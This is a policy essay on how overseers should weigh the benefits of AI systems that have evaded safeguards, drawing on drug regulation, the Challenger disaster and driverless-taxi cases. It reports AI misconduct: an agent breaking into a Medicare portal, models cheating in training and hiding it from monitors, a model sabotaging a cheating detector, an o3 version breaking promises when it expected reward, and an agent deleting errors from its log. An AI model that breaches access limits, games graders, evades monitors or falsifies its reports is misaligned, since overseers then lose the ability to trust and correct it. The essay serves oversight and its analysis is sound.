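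Such errors usually make the system look better than it is, because it has more reason to hide failures than successes. Simulations like PROTECT's start from the recorded results, so they would not reveal these errors.

Distrusting every score would be an overcorrection, because it would leave the overseer with no evidence of the system's benefits. Even a small violation could then end the use of a valuable system. The overseer would also be ignoring independent outcome data, such as deaths recorded in a public register.

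The overseer should first account for doubt about the existing scores by widening the range for every score that the system could have influenced, leaving the independent data alone, and recalculating the total. The row added for the harm of lost oversight should then cover only the risk of undetected failures from now on. Keeping past records separate from future failures avoids counting the same loss twice. The FDA did something similar with the cosmetic device when it treated the complaint backlog as a source of uncertainty about the risk.

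If the better option changes within the widened range, the overseer cannot use the model to settle the decision. The overseer can still use it to find which uncertain figure matters most and check that one first.

### Rare but very large losses

An expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. A 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $1 billion is an expected loss of $100,000. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $10 million. For a kind of failure that has never happened, an overseer may have no good way to choose between those two probabilities.

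A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than people tend to think. If a failure has not occurred in n independent uses, its probability could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. One example in the device guidance is an implant with no serious injuries among 3,000 patients, which is compatible with a risk of 1 in 1,000. For an AI system that has evaded oversight, this upper limit is too low, because copies of a model can fail together and some failures may be missing from the record.

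A model's scales can also understate a very large loss. The rosiglitazone group's heart failure scale stopped at 4%, and the rate among patients on the drug was already 3.69%. If the true rate had been 8%, the drug would have scored only one point lower unless the group had widened the scale. A scale used to assess an AI system should therefore extend to the worst outcome reviewers find believable.

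The project team that studied Benlysta prepared a chart that gave no weight to the drug's theoretical dangers. Overseers of AI could likewise total the benefits and risks with and without the possible catastrophe, to see whether their decision depends on a guess about it. They could also set a limit on the worst plausible loss, however large the benefits. Because people can imagine a disaster from almost any capable system, the limit should apply only when there is evidence for how the disaster could happen, such as an earlier escape from containment.

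### Risks to people who get none of the benefit

The FDA considers how much risk patients will accept, which makes sense when the people who bear the risk also receive the benefit. The users of an AI system cannot accept a risk on behalf of outsiders such as Hugging Face.

Drug regulators count some harm to people other than the patient, such as harm from opioid misuse. The FDA also considers the risk of transmission when it reviews a vaccine or a drug for an infectious disease. But in a weighted sum, a large gain for users can cancel out a serious injury to someone else. An overseer can prevent this by calculating a separate balance for people who don't use the system.

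A workable rule would be to keep the added risk to outsiders small, give them a way to report harm, and compensate those who are hurt. Forbidding any added risk would be too strict, because it would also forbid ambulances, which endanger other drivers. Evasion makes even the more lenient rule hard to meet, because outsiders may not know which system harmed them.

### Choosing the alternative

A benefit-risk balance can change completely depending on the alternative. The rosiglitazone group had planned to include pioglitazone but dropped it because the patients in the pioglitazone trial were too different to compare. We can therefore use the scores of 43 and 35 to judge whether to add rosiglitazone to older drugs, but not whether to choose it over pioglitazone, the comparison the FDA stressed.

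The alternatives to an AI system include an earlier version, a competitor's product, human staff and the same system with fewer permissions. An alternative built on the same underlying model may have the same fault. An alternative also has to be available in time, because a better system that takes a year to install won't help people who need one next week.

A system that hides its failures will look better than an alternative that reports them. If human staff record eight serious refund errors a month and the AI agent's log lists two, the agent seems four times as safe. But if the log could be missing up to eight errors, the agent may have made anywhere from two to ten, and the staff may be the safer choice.

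## What tolerating a useful violation teaches developers and models

A tolerated violation is a known breach that brings no restriction or penalty because the system is useful. An overseer who tolerates a serious violation may be right about that system and still cause harm, because other developers learn what they can get away with. AI models can learn a similar lesson more directly, because developers train them by rewarding whatever scores well.

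### The arithmetic of deterrence

Suppose breaking a safeguard is worth 10 to a developer, perhaps because its product reaches customers sooner. Suppose also that overseers catch 30% of such breaches, and a developer they catch loses 50 in business during the suspension. The expected loss from a breach is 0.3 × 50 = 15, which is more than the gain of 10, so a developer that weighs the two will comply.

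Suppose overseers spare 60% of the systems they catch because people find them useful. The expected loss from a breach falls to 0.3 × 0.4 × 50 = 6, which is less than the gain. The gain exceeds the expected loss once overseers spare more than a third of the systems they catch.

Overseers who want to go on sparing useful systems can restore deterrence by catching more breaches, or by fining every developer they catch.

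| Policy | Expected cost of a breach | Does a breach worth 10 pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend every system caught | 0.3 × 50 = 15 | No |
| Spare 60% of them | 0.3 × 0.4 × 50 = 6 | Yes |
| Spare 60%, but catch 60% of breaches | 0.6 × 0.4 × 50 = 12 | No |
| Spare 60%, but fine every developer caught 15 | 0.3 × (0.4 × 50 + 15) = 10.5 | No, but only just |

Developers vary widely around the 60% average. A developer that is sure its system will be spared has an expected cost of zero, while one with a mediocre product still faces the full 15. Leniency therefore weakens deterrence most for the systems people value most, which probably also have the most users. It also gives developers a reason to make customers dependent on a system before anyone examines it closely.

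The same calculation applies to the many breaches that come from neglect, where the developer gains only the money it saved on precautions. If better containment costs 4 and halves the chance of a breach, a developer facing an expected penalty of 15 will buy it because the expected penalty falls by 7.5, but a developer facing an expected penalty of 6 won't, because the reduction is only 3.

All this assumes that someone at the developer calculates whether a violation is worth the penalty. An engineer with a deadline may never think about penalties, and deterrence works on that engineer only if the company has turned the threat into rules and habits.

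### Why a promise to suspend is hard to believe

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the underlying problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), using a flood plain as one example. A government doesn't want people to build houses there, so it says it will not pay for dams and levees. But once people have moved in, protecting them is the best policy. People foresee this and build anyway. The government makes a sensible choice at each stage but ends up worse off than if it had been unable to change its mind.

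An overseer of AI is in the same position. Before a hospital installs a warning system, the overseer's best policy is to threaten suspension for any serious evasion. After an evasion, suspending the system can't undo the breach and would take help away from patients on the wards. Keeping it will often look best, even to an overseer who meant the threat.

The lesson that developers and models learn from a tolerated violation is a good argument for fixed rules, such as the US requirement to withdraw a drug approved on an untrue statement. EU law leaves the regulator a choice, which protects patients better in the case at hand but makes the threat of withdrawal less believable. A compromise is to require some consequence for a violation but let the overseer choose which, so that it could keep a valuable system running.

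A hospital can also make its threat to suspend a system more believable by giving the decision to someone who isn't responsible for the system's results, or by keeping a substitute ready so that suspension does less harm. A national regulator has more reason to be strict, because its treatment of one firm affects how hundreds of others behave, while a hospital that faces this decision once in ten years gains little from a reputation for strictness.

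Making a pause the default also helps. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI adopted a rule for severe alerts from its monitoring of models' reasoning. If staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they should pause the activity. Under such a rule, staff don't have to persuade anyone that a valuable run should stop. But OpenAI wrote the rule for itself, and a rule works only if people carry it out promptly, as the slow manual stop on 20 September showed.

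### Why automatic suspension discourages disclosure

Strict enforcement also discourages developers from reporting breaches, and overseers learn about many breaches only through those reports. Suppose a report automatically leads to a suspension in which the developer loses 50 units of value, while silence carries a 30% chance of the same suspension. The developer loses 50 units by reporting but an average of 15 by staying silent, so it will keep quiet.

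Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who study the economics of law, modelled self-reporting in 1994. A developer that hides a breach expects to lose the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught, so it will report if the penalty for a reported breach is slightly lower than that. If the penalty for hiding is 50 and the chance of being caught is 30%, the penalty for reporting should be just under 15. Deterrence hardly changes, because a developer considering a breach still expects to lose almost 15. The overseer also saves the expense of investigating developers that report.

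Leniency towards hidden breaches ruins this scheme. If overseers spare 60% of the useful systems they catch, the average penalty for hiding a breach is only 6, so a developer will report one only if the penalty for reporting is below 6. But the breach is worth 10, so the developer would still gain by committing it and then reporting it.

Evasion of oversight also weakens the incentive to report, because it can leave few traces. A developer that finds such a breach may put the chance of being caught at 5%, so a penalty of 50 for hiding it becomes an expected penalty of 2.5. If the penalty for a reported breach is 10, the overseer would have to raise the penalty for hiding above 200 to make reporting the better choice. Raising the chance of discovery is usually more practical, for instance by giving outsiders access to records or protecting employees who report.

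If the timing of a report doesn't affect the penalty, companies have a reason to delay it, as the AveXis case shows. Frank, in *AveXis Knew of 'Manipulated' Data in Zolgensma Application*, cites a report that the company learned of the manipulated animal data on 14 March 2019. The FDA approved the gene therapy on 24 May, and AveXis told the agency about the data on 28 June, 106 days after it reportedly found out. The company said it had waited for interim conclusions from its investigation. That may be true, but reporting before 24 May could have delayed the approval of a treatment with a list price of $2.125 million. Reporting afterwards led to a public rebuke and a threat of civil or criminal penalties, and the FDA then closed the matter without further action. Whatever AveXis intended, another company could reasonably conclude that it is better off waiting for approval before it reports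 a problem.

The FDA had a case for leniency, since AveXis did eventually come forward. A better policy would have rewarded the company for reporting but still penalised it for the delay.

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, drawn from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after searching billions of old training and test runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reported Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's complaint that the company had taken too long.

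For up to 54 of those 83 days, OpenAI seems not to have known about the breach, which was a failure of monitoring. For at least 29 days, it knew and chose not to tell the agency. If critics treat these two failures alike, a rival may conclude that searching its own old records is a mistake. A reporting deadline should therefore run from the day of discovery, and developers should have a separate duty to keep looking for breaches.

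The report also has to reach someone who will read it promptly. OpenAI emailed its report to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where it went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, but neither side could have been sure of this at the start.

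Leniency for developers who report breaches should not extend to safety measures. If a reported breach shows that a system is dangerous, the overseer still has to stop it, and the developer will feel that as a penalty even if it isn't called one. The reward for reporting has to take other forms, such as a smaller fine or a faster review.

### Overdue drug trials

Drug regulation offers some evidence of what happens when a useful product stays on sale after its maker misses an obligation. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, if the company agrees to run a further trial to confirm that patients benefit. Because the drug is already on sale during that trial, the company has less to gain from finishing it and may have a lot to lose.

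The inspector general's office at the US health department examined the FDA's accelerated approvals in 2022, in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. The FDA had granted 278 of these approvals since 1992, and 104 still had incomplete confirmatory trials, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *One Third of Accelerated Approvals Have Delayed Confirmatory Trials*. Many of those trials were not yet due, but about a third of the 104 approvals had trials past their planned dates. Four companies were more than five years late, according to Medical Economics' *FDA accelerates drug approvals but then some follow up trials lag*. FDAnews' *Accelerated Approval Drugs Stay on Market for Years Without Showing Benefit* put public spending on 18 drugs with overdue trials at $23.8 billion.

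Researchers quoted by HCPLive said that manufacturers "face few consequences for delays". That fits the deterrence argument, but delays also have other possible explanations. Standard treatments change during a trial, and drugs pass from one company to another. Patients may also be reluctant to join a trial and risk getting the comparison treatment when their doctor can prescribe the new drug.

Congress changed the law in December 2022. According to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff, the FDA gained more power to make sure a confirmatory trial is under way before it approves a drug, and companies must now report progress every six months. This deals directly with the commitment problem, which arises because the FDA's only strong threat after approval is to withdraw the drug, and it may not want to do that. Before approval, it can simply wait without taking the drug away from patients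 who already use it.

Some evidence supports starting confirmatory studies early. MedPath's *Study Highlights Delays in Confirmatory Studies for Accelerated FDA Approvals* describes research in which 37% of the studies already under way at approval missed their deadlines, compared with 61% of those that began later. The percentages imply a sample of only about 45 studies, and studies that start earlier have a head start anyway. The comparison also doesn't test the new law, whose effect on delays remains unclear. HHS OIG's January 2025 follow-up review, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, identified worrying approvals for three of 24 drugs. Two of the three had left the market, so the threat of removal is real. The third was still on sale, with its confirmatory trial delayed.

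### How breaches became normal before Challenger

People can come to tolerate a danger without weighing penalties. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. Engineers had first seen damage to such seals in 1981. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how NASA and its contractor dealt with each new sign of damage. They analysed it, found a reason to think the risk acceptable, and flew again. They took each safe return as evidence that they could accept slightly more damage the next time. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

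Vaughan argued that the managers had mostly followed NASA's own procedures, and that their idea of normal had shifted. She rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. A larger fine would not have deterred them, because they didn't believe they were doing anything wrong.

OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let a test run continue partly resembles NASA's case. Staff knew about the agents' message board, and similar behaviour in May had led to no disaster. But NASA's standards shifted over years, while OpenAI's staff had weeks. Hindsight also makes both cases look clearer than they were. Engineers accept thousands of anomalies that never lead to an accident, and an organisation that stopped for every one would get little done.

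Overseers can make it easier to notice when repeated exceptions loosen a limit. Whoever allows a system to keep running after a breach should record the reason, the limit that now applies and the date the permission ends. Someone else should decide whether to renew it, judging the system against the original limit rather than the last exception.

### Penalising the firm and keeping the product

A fine is the obvious way to penalize a company when patients need its product. In 2009 Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion, including a criminal fine of $1.195 billion, to settle US charges over its marketing. It was then the largest health-care fraud settlement in US history. Pfizer's salespeople had promoted the painkiller Bextra for uses and doses that the FDA had refused to approve because of safety concerns.

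Pfizer's settlement also covered its marketing of the antipsychotic Geodon, the antibiotic Zyvox and the nerve-pain drug Lyrica. All three stayed on sale, so patients kept their medicines while the company paid. They are better examples of keeping a product than Bextra, which had been off the market since 2005.

The case also shows the limits of this approach. Conviction for a serious health-care fraud bars a company from the Medicare and Medicaid programmes, which would have cut millions of American patients off from Pfizer's other drugs. A subsidiary pleaded guilty instead, and Pfizer stayed in the programmes. The threat of the harshest penalty was not believable because carrying it out would have hurt patients, and a threat to suspend a useful product is often not believable for the same reason. The $2.3 billion Pfizer paid was less than 5% of its revenue that year. The company had settled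 a similar case in 2004, over the epilepsy drug Neurontin. A prosecutor said in 2009 that Pfizer had been breaking the same laws elsewhere in its business while it negotiated that settlement.

A fine must therefore be large relative to the firm's gain and rise sharply for repeat violations. An AI developer could also be required to compensate outsiders, or be barred from releasing new models until it fixes the fault, which would take nothing away from existing users.

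Fining the firm works best when people at the firm committed the violation. Pfizer's salespeople could change their conduct without any change to the drug. If an AI model has itself learned to evade safeguards, a fine gives its developer a reason to fix it but doesn't change the model's behaviour.

### How training rewards violations

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program called a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a violation scores well, training makes the model more likely to repeat it, even if no developer decided to tolerate it.

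The models behind the Hugging Face attack were rewarded for cheating during training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it, and received a reward. When OpenAI searched its training records after the attack, it found that cheating had become more common as training went on. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as frequent, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, increased sharply. OpenAI points out that it sometimes wants a model to find a clever shortcut, which makes it hard to draw the line between cheating and acceptable shortcuts.

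A small number of violations in training data can be enough to teach a model to cheat. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave eight small models arithmetic puzzles along with the program that checked their answers, which they could alter. Only two learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. Models that hadn't cheated were then trained to imitate about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to cheat, before undergoing the same reinforcement learning. One of them went on to cheat on 96% of the puzzles, though at least one other hardly cheated at all. The cheating also spread to ordinary programming problems, where the share of passing solutions that cheated rose from 4% to 41% in the worst model.

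Developers often train new models on the output of older ones. If a developer keeps using a model that cheats because its results are good, the next model may learn to cheat too. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before training, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved more puzzles honestly than with any other method they tried.

### When penalties teach concealment

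Developers can penalise cheating during training, but the model may learn to evade detection instead. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model that could pass programming problems by tampering with the tests, and deducted points whenever a monitor flagged an answer as cheating. The monitors were accurate before training began, but most training runs still ended in cheating because the model learned to get past them.

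One monitor was a larger language model that read the answers. Under its supervision, the share of cheating answers with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and these explanations made the monitor more likely to miss the cheating. Three other language models that played no part in the training also became much worse at spotting it. Adding a second AI monitor may therefore help less than an overseer expects.

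The researchers also simulated monitors that made random mistakes, which left the model no pattern to exploit. These worked as well as the real monitors or better, even when they were right only 70% of the time. At 90% accuracy, the calculation resembles the one for developers. A cheating answer earned 3.5 points and lost 3 if flagged, so it was worth 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average. An honest attempt was worth more, about 1.25 points, even though the model solved only about a third of the problems.

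Small penalties did not stop the cheating, while large ones stopped it more often. But where the monitor read the model's internal activity, large penalties also increased the incentive to alter that activity and avoid detection. *HACKTRACE* (2026) also found that only strong penalties suppressed cheating. Its monitor remained more effective, and one model cheated in 96% of its passing answers without a penalty and 4% with one. A cruder monitor based on word counts failed because the model learned to avoid the words that signaled cheating.

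So penalties can work if the monitor is hard to fool. But these models were small and their cheating was simple, and a more capable model might find gaps that these did not. A developer should keep some of its checks out of training. Once a model has trained against a monitor, and the monitor flags nothing, the model may have stopped cheating or may have learned to hide it.

### When cheating spreads to other conduct

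In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether cheating on programming tasks affects how a model behaves elsewhere. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew could be exploited. Around the time it learned to cheat, the model also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims and cooperated with malicious users. When asked to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

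The researchers then added a line to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. It seems to matter whether the model learns to pass these tests by any means, as asked, or to break rules whenever that helps it.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) had described the method a month earlier in *Inoculation Prompting*. If training will reward a bad behaviour, the developer asks for that behaviour in the training instructions and leaves the request out after training. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) suggest that the method works because the request accounts for behaviour that would otherwise imply bad intent.

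*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports an independent test that supports the Anthropic result but narrows its scope. Jose and Stastny trained an open model on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that it could pass only by cheating. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned on unrelated tests, but those trained with explicit permission to cheat scored about the same as models that had never learned to. Jose and Stastny then tried a broader kind of permission by training the model, before the reinforcement learning, on 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a helpful way to find faults. The model's output expressed approval of cheating, but after learning to cheat it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. They also cite another replication that found no measurable benefit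 from permission.

Permission can also leave a problem that ordinary tests miss. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained with permission behaved well in standard tests but badly when the wording resembled their training instructions, even if it said the opposite. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar problem. Dubiński and colleagues also found it after two common repairs, mixing good examples into the training data and adding them afterwards. Good test results after retraining are therefore weak evidence that the problem is gone, unless the tests include situations like the one in which the model first misbehaved.

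Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, asked whether a model behaves well because its developer wants it to or because it expects a reward. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other, the two preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it.

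| Version of OpenAI's o3 model | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. Training a different model to cheat raised its tendency to follow the grader on a neutral question of programming style from 33 points to 86. In another model, that tendency rose only from 2 to 15. The o3 versions came from a research run without safety training, so the figures don't describe the product OpenAI sold. The increase over training was also weaker on some programming tests.

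The result makes good behaviour under supervision less reassuring. The late version was more honest than the other when it believed honesty would be rewarded, but far less honest when it didn't. The experiment also shows that documents alone can change what a model expects to be rewarded. Future models will probably train on news reports about systems that broke rules and stayed in use. Nobody has shown that such reports affect them, but the possibility is a reason to publish the penalty along with the violation.

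### Changing a bad rule openly

Sometimes the safeguard is the problem, as with the hospital's limit of ten alerts per shift. If an eleventh alert saves a patient, punishing the breach would be perverse, but if the hospital ignores it, its staff and the developer learn that the limits are optional. The hospital can instead raise the limit to allow such alerts and continue to enforce its other limits.

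The training experiments give this idea some support, since explicit permission largely prevented cheating from spreading into other misconduct. But Anthropic's model still cheated almost every time, so a developer should never permit an act that is dangerous in itself. Permission also worked better as a specific instruction for the task than as a general belief that cheating is fine. For the hospital, that means writing "up to 15 alerts per shift on this ward" rather than "use your judgement about limits".

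If a developer profits from breaking a rule and the overseer then rewrites the rule in its favour, other developers will learn that breaking rules is a way to change them. Competitors will also have lost business by obeying the old rule. The overseer can avoid this by applying the new rule only to future conduct, giving every developer the same permission, and imposing a modest penalty for the old breach if the developer could have asked first. A developer that exceeded the limit for six months had time to ask, unlike the warning system with its eleventh alert.

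A new rule does not excuse concealment either. If the system deleted its record of the extra alert, raising the limit to 15 resolves the problem with the alerts, but the hospital still has a system that falsifies its log. A model trained under the old rule may also keep behaving as it did under that rule, so the hospital should test it again under the new one.

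## Choosing between keeping, restricting, suspending and withdrawing

After establishing the facts, checking the benefit and weighing it against the risk, an overseer still has to choose one of the four options. Six questions can guide the choice. They go in a fixed order because an overseer who can't see what a system is doing can't trust the answers to the later questions.

### Six questions in order

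1. Can overseers still see what the system does, and halt it? They need records that the system can't alter and a shutdown procedure that somebody has tested recently. If either is missing, they should suspend the system before they consider its benefits. The exception is a system whose sudden loss would endanger people. In that case staff should check its work by hand until the operator can switch it off safely.
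2. Does independent evidence of benefit remain for the use under review? If not, the overseer has nothing to set against the risk, and the system should stop until its developer supplies some.
3. Can someone enforce a restriction from outside the system, as a hospital does when it closes a network connection?
4. How large is the worst plausible loss, and can anyone reverse it? A company can usually recover a mistaken refund, but nobody can make a leaked medical record private again.
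5. Is there an alternative that people could start using in time and that doesn't share the fault?
6. Did the system or its developer conceal the breach, or did the breach happen again after a correction?

| Question | Keep running | Restrict | Suspend | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can overseers see and halt it? | Yes | Yes, within the permitted uses | No, but a repair is likely | No, and repairs have failed |
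| Independent evidence of benefit? | Yes, for every current use | Yes, for some uses | Too little, but the developer could collect it | None after a fair chance to collect it |
| Restriction enforceable from outside? | Not needed | Yes | Not yet | No, and nobody can build one |
| Worst plausible loss? | Small and reversible | Serious, but the restriction would prevent it | Severe or irreversible | Severe or irreversible even after repair |
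| Alternative? | None as good | None for some users | One that will do for a while | One that will do permanently |
| Concealed or repeated? | Neither | Repeated, but openly | Concealed, or repeated after a serious repair | Concealed by the developer, or repeated after several repairs |

The answers will rarely all fall in one column. Losing the ability to monitor a system, or to halt it, is enough to justify suspension whatever the other answers are. If overseers can still do both and have some reliable evidence of benefit, they should choose the mildest option that keeps the worst plausible loss tolerable. How much inconvenience they should accept then depends partly on the available alternatives. If the evasion was concealed or repeated, they should move one step closer to withdrawal, because the next promise of good behaviour is less believable.

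Suppose an AI agent that handles refunds for a shop has been deleting its own errors from its log. The shop can still see every refund in the payment company's records, which also show that customers get their money faster than before. The shop can ask the payment company to block any refund above $50 and to stop after 200 a day, which limits the loss to $10,000 a day. If the agent hadn't hidden its errors, the shop could keep using it under those limits. Because it did, the shop should suspend it until the log is somewhere the agent can't reach. Staff can handle refunds in the meantime.

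### Who has to prove what

When a system has broken a rule but its overseers can still see everything it does, anyone who wants to stop it should have to justify doing so. For example, a hospital's scheduling tool doesn't become more dangerous because its annual report is late.

Once a system has evaded its safeguards, the burden of proof should shift to the developer or operator, who has the records and can run the tests. They should have to show that oversight works again and that the benefit is real. If the overseer had to prove harm instead, a system that destroyed the evidence of its failures would be safer from suspension than one that kept it. California took this approach when it barred Waymo's driverless taxis from its freeways in November 2026. The restriction lasts until the company corrects the faults, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

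A developer can't prove that its system will never evade oversight again, so the overseer has to specify what evidence would be enough. Before withdrawing a system, the overseer should also explain why neither a repair nor a restriction would be adequate. It doesn't have to prove that the system is harmful, just as European regulators didn't have to prove that Tavneos doesn't work.

### A ladder of restrictions

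*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, is an early and still useful account of the options between leaving a model alone and switching it off. It borrows from the way security teams respond to computer break-ins. The options include limits on who may use a model, how often, with which features and for what purposes. The paper also covers several kinds of shutdown, from taking the model off the market to destroying it, and a ban on bringing a model back until an independent review approves it.

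They intended developers to combine these measures. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, criminals use a model's agents for cyberattacks, and the developer caps the number of requests per hour for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. In another, attackers defeat a model's filters. The developer considers letting approved customers keep their access but decides against it, because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

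The table adapts their list to a system that has evaded oversight. Human approval is an addition to it.

| Restriction | Examples | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block known abusers, or admit only approved users | Stolen accounts |
| Uses | Ban high-stakes uses, or offer a version trained for one task | Users who ignore the ban |
| Permissions | Remove web access, other software tools or the power to set new tasks | A gap in the barrier |
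| Rate | Cap requests, actions or the number of copies running | A harm that takes only one action |
| Human sign-off | Require a person to approve each risky step | A person who is rushed or misinformed |

Limits on permissions are usually the most valuable restriction for a system that looks for ways around barriers, because they remove the means of doing harm. Limiting the number of users does little if the danger comes from the model itself. Limiting how fast the system can act won't prevent a bad act, but it gives people more time to notice one.

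Some restrictions should start automatically, as O'Brien and colleagues recommend for failures that happen fast, while others need a person's judgement. They also warn that developers can't enforce restrictions on a model once they have published it for anyone to download. A hospital that runs its own copy of such a model can still restrict that copy, but nobody can withdraw the other copies.

Developments since 2023 add three points to their account. They wrote about models customers were already using, but OpenAI's worst incidents in 2026 happened during training and testing, so developers need the same controls over unreleased models. Perez recommends stopping an agent with controls that the model is less able to interfere with, such as cancelling its credentials. Restrictions can also depend on the place or the weather, as they do for driverless taxis. When Waymo found that its cars might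 drive into standing water on faster roads, it tightened its weather limits while it worked on a repair, according to a recall notice from the NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

Human sign-off can also make an outcome worse, as it did with a driverless taxi in Austin, Texas. On 12 January 2026 the Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus while its stop signs were still out. Nobody was hurt. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this account from video evidence.

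An approval step needs testing like any other safeguard. An operator can include cases with known answers, without telling the reviewers which they are, and count how often the reviewers get them wrong. If the system has evaded oversight, reviewers should also see evidence selected independently of the system.

### Cruise and the missing part of the story

Two driverless taxi companies have had trouble with the same California regulator, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), and it treated them very differently.

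In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her. Three weeks later the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a human driver. It said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise showed officials a video that ended before the dragging, and they learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown them the whole video.

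A later California State Assembly paper lists Cruise as the only company to have lost both its deployment and driverless testing permits. The suspension had no fixed end, and in practice it became a withdrawal.

The injury alone might have justified a suspension. But a regulator that believes a company left the worst part out of its account also can't rely on what the company says about its other cars. The DMV's complaint was about the company's conduct, so a software repair could not have resolved it.

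### How good Waymo's safety record is

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has much better evidence of benefit than most AI systems. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
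|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo counts every such crash involving its cars, whoever was at fault. It gets the crashes from reports that driverless car companies must file with the NHTSA, and checks serious injuries against police records. The human benchmark comes from police crash reports and estimates of miles driven. Waymo adjusts this benchmark to reflect where in each city its cars drive most, since some streets are more dangerous than others.

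It also raises the human injury rate, because the NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be 3.77 × 0.68, or about 2.56, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes. The figure for serious injuries is not adjusted, but it rests on very few events, since the percentages imply about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

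Waymo supplies both the crash reports and the mileage, so the overseer should ask whether it could have altered them unnoticed. If Waymo altered a crash report, an injured person, a police force or an insurer would often have a record that contradicted it. The mileage is harder for outsiders to check. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles, took its mileage from Waymo's website. But Waymo would have to overstate its mileage more than fivefold to account for the whole difference in injury crashes, which seems very unlikely.

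A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also found a large benefit. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. The institute has some connection to Waymo, whose website features it under research partners.

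The record is strong evidence about city streets but weak evidence about freeways, which is its main limit. The cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, as analysts pointed out to Quartz (2026), and the human benchmark leaves out freeways.

### Waymo's repeated violations

Waymo's trouble with school buses came from two conflicting rules. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop sign is out. Waymo had also programmed its cars to keep out of the way of buses. After a software update in August 2025, some cars stopped for a school bus, calculated that they might be blocking it, and drove on, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company found the first case on 22 September, decided on a repair on 30 October, and had updated all 3,067 cars by 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic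 citations and no collisions.

In December Waymo declared a recall. A software recall means reporting a defect to the regulator and updating the cars, which can stay in service.

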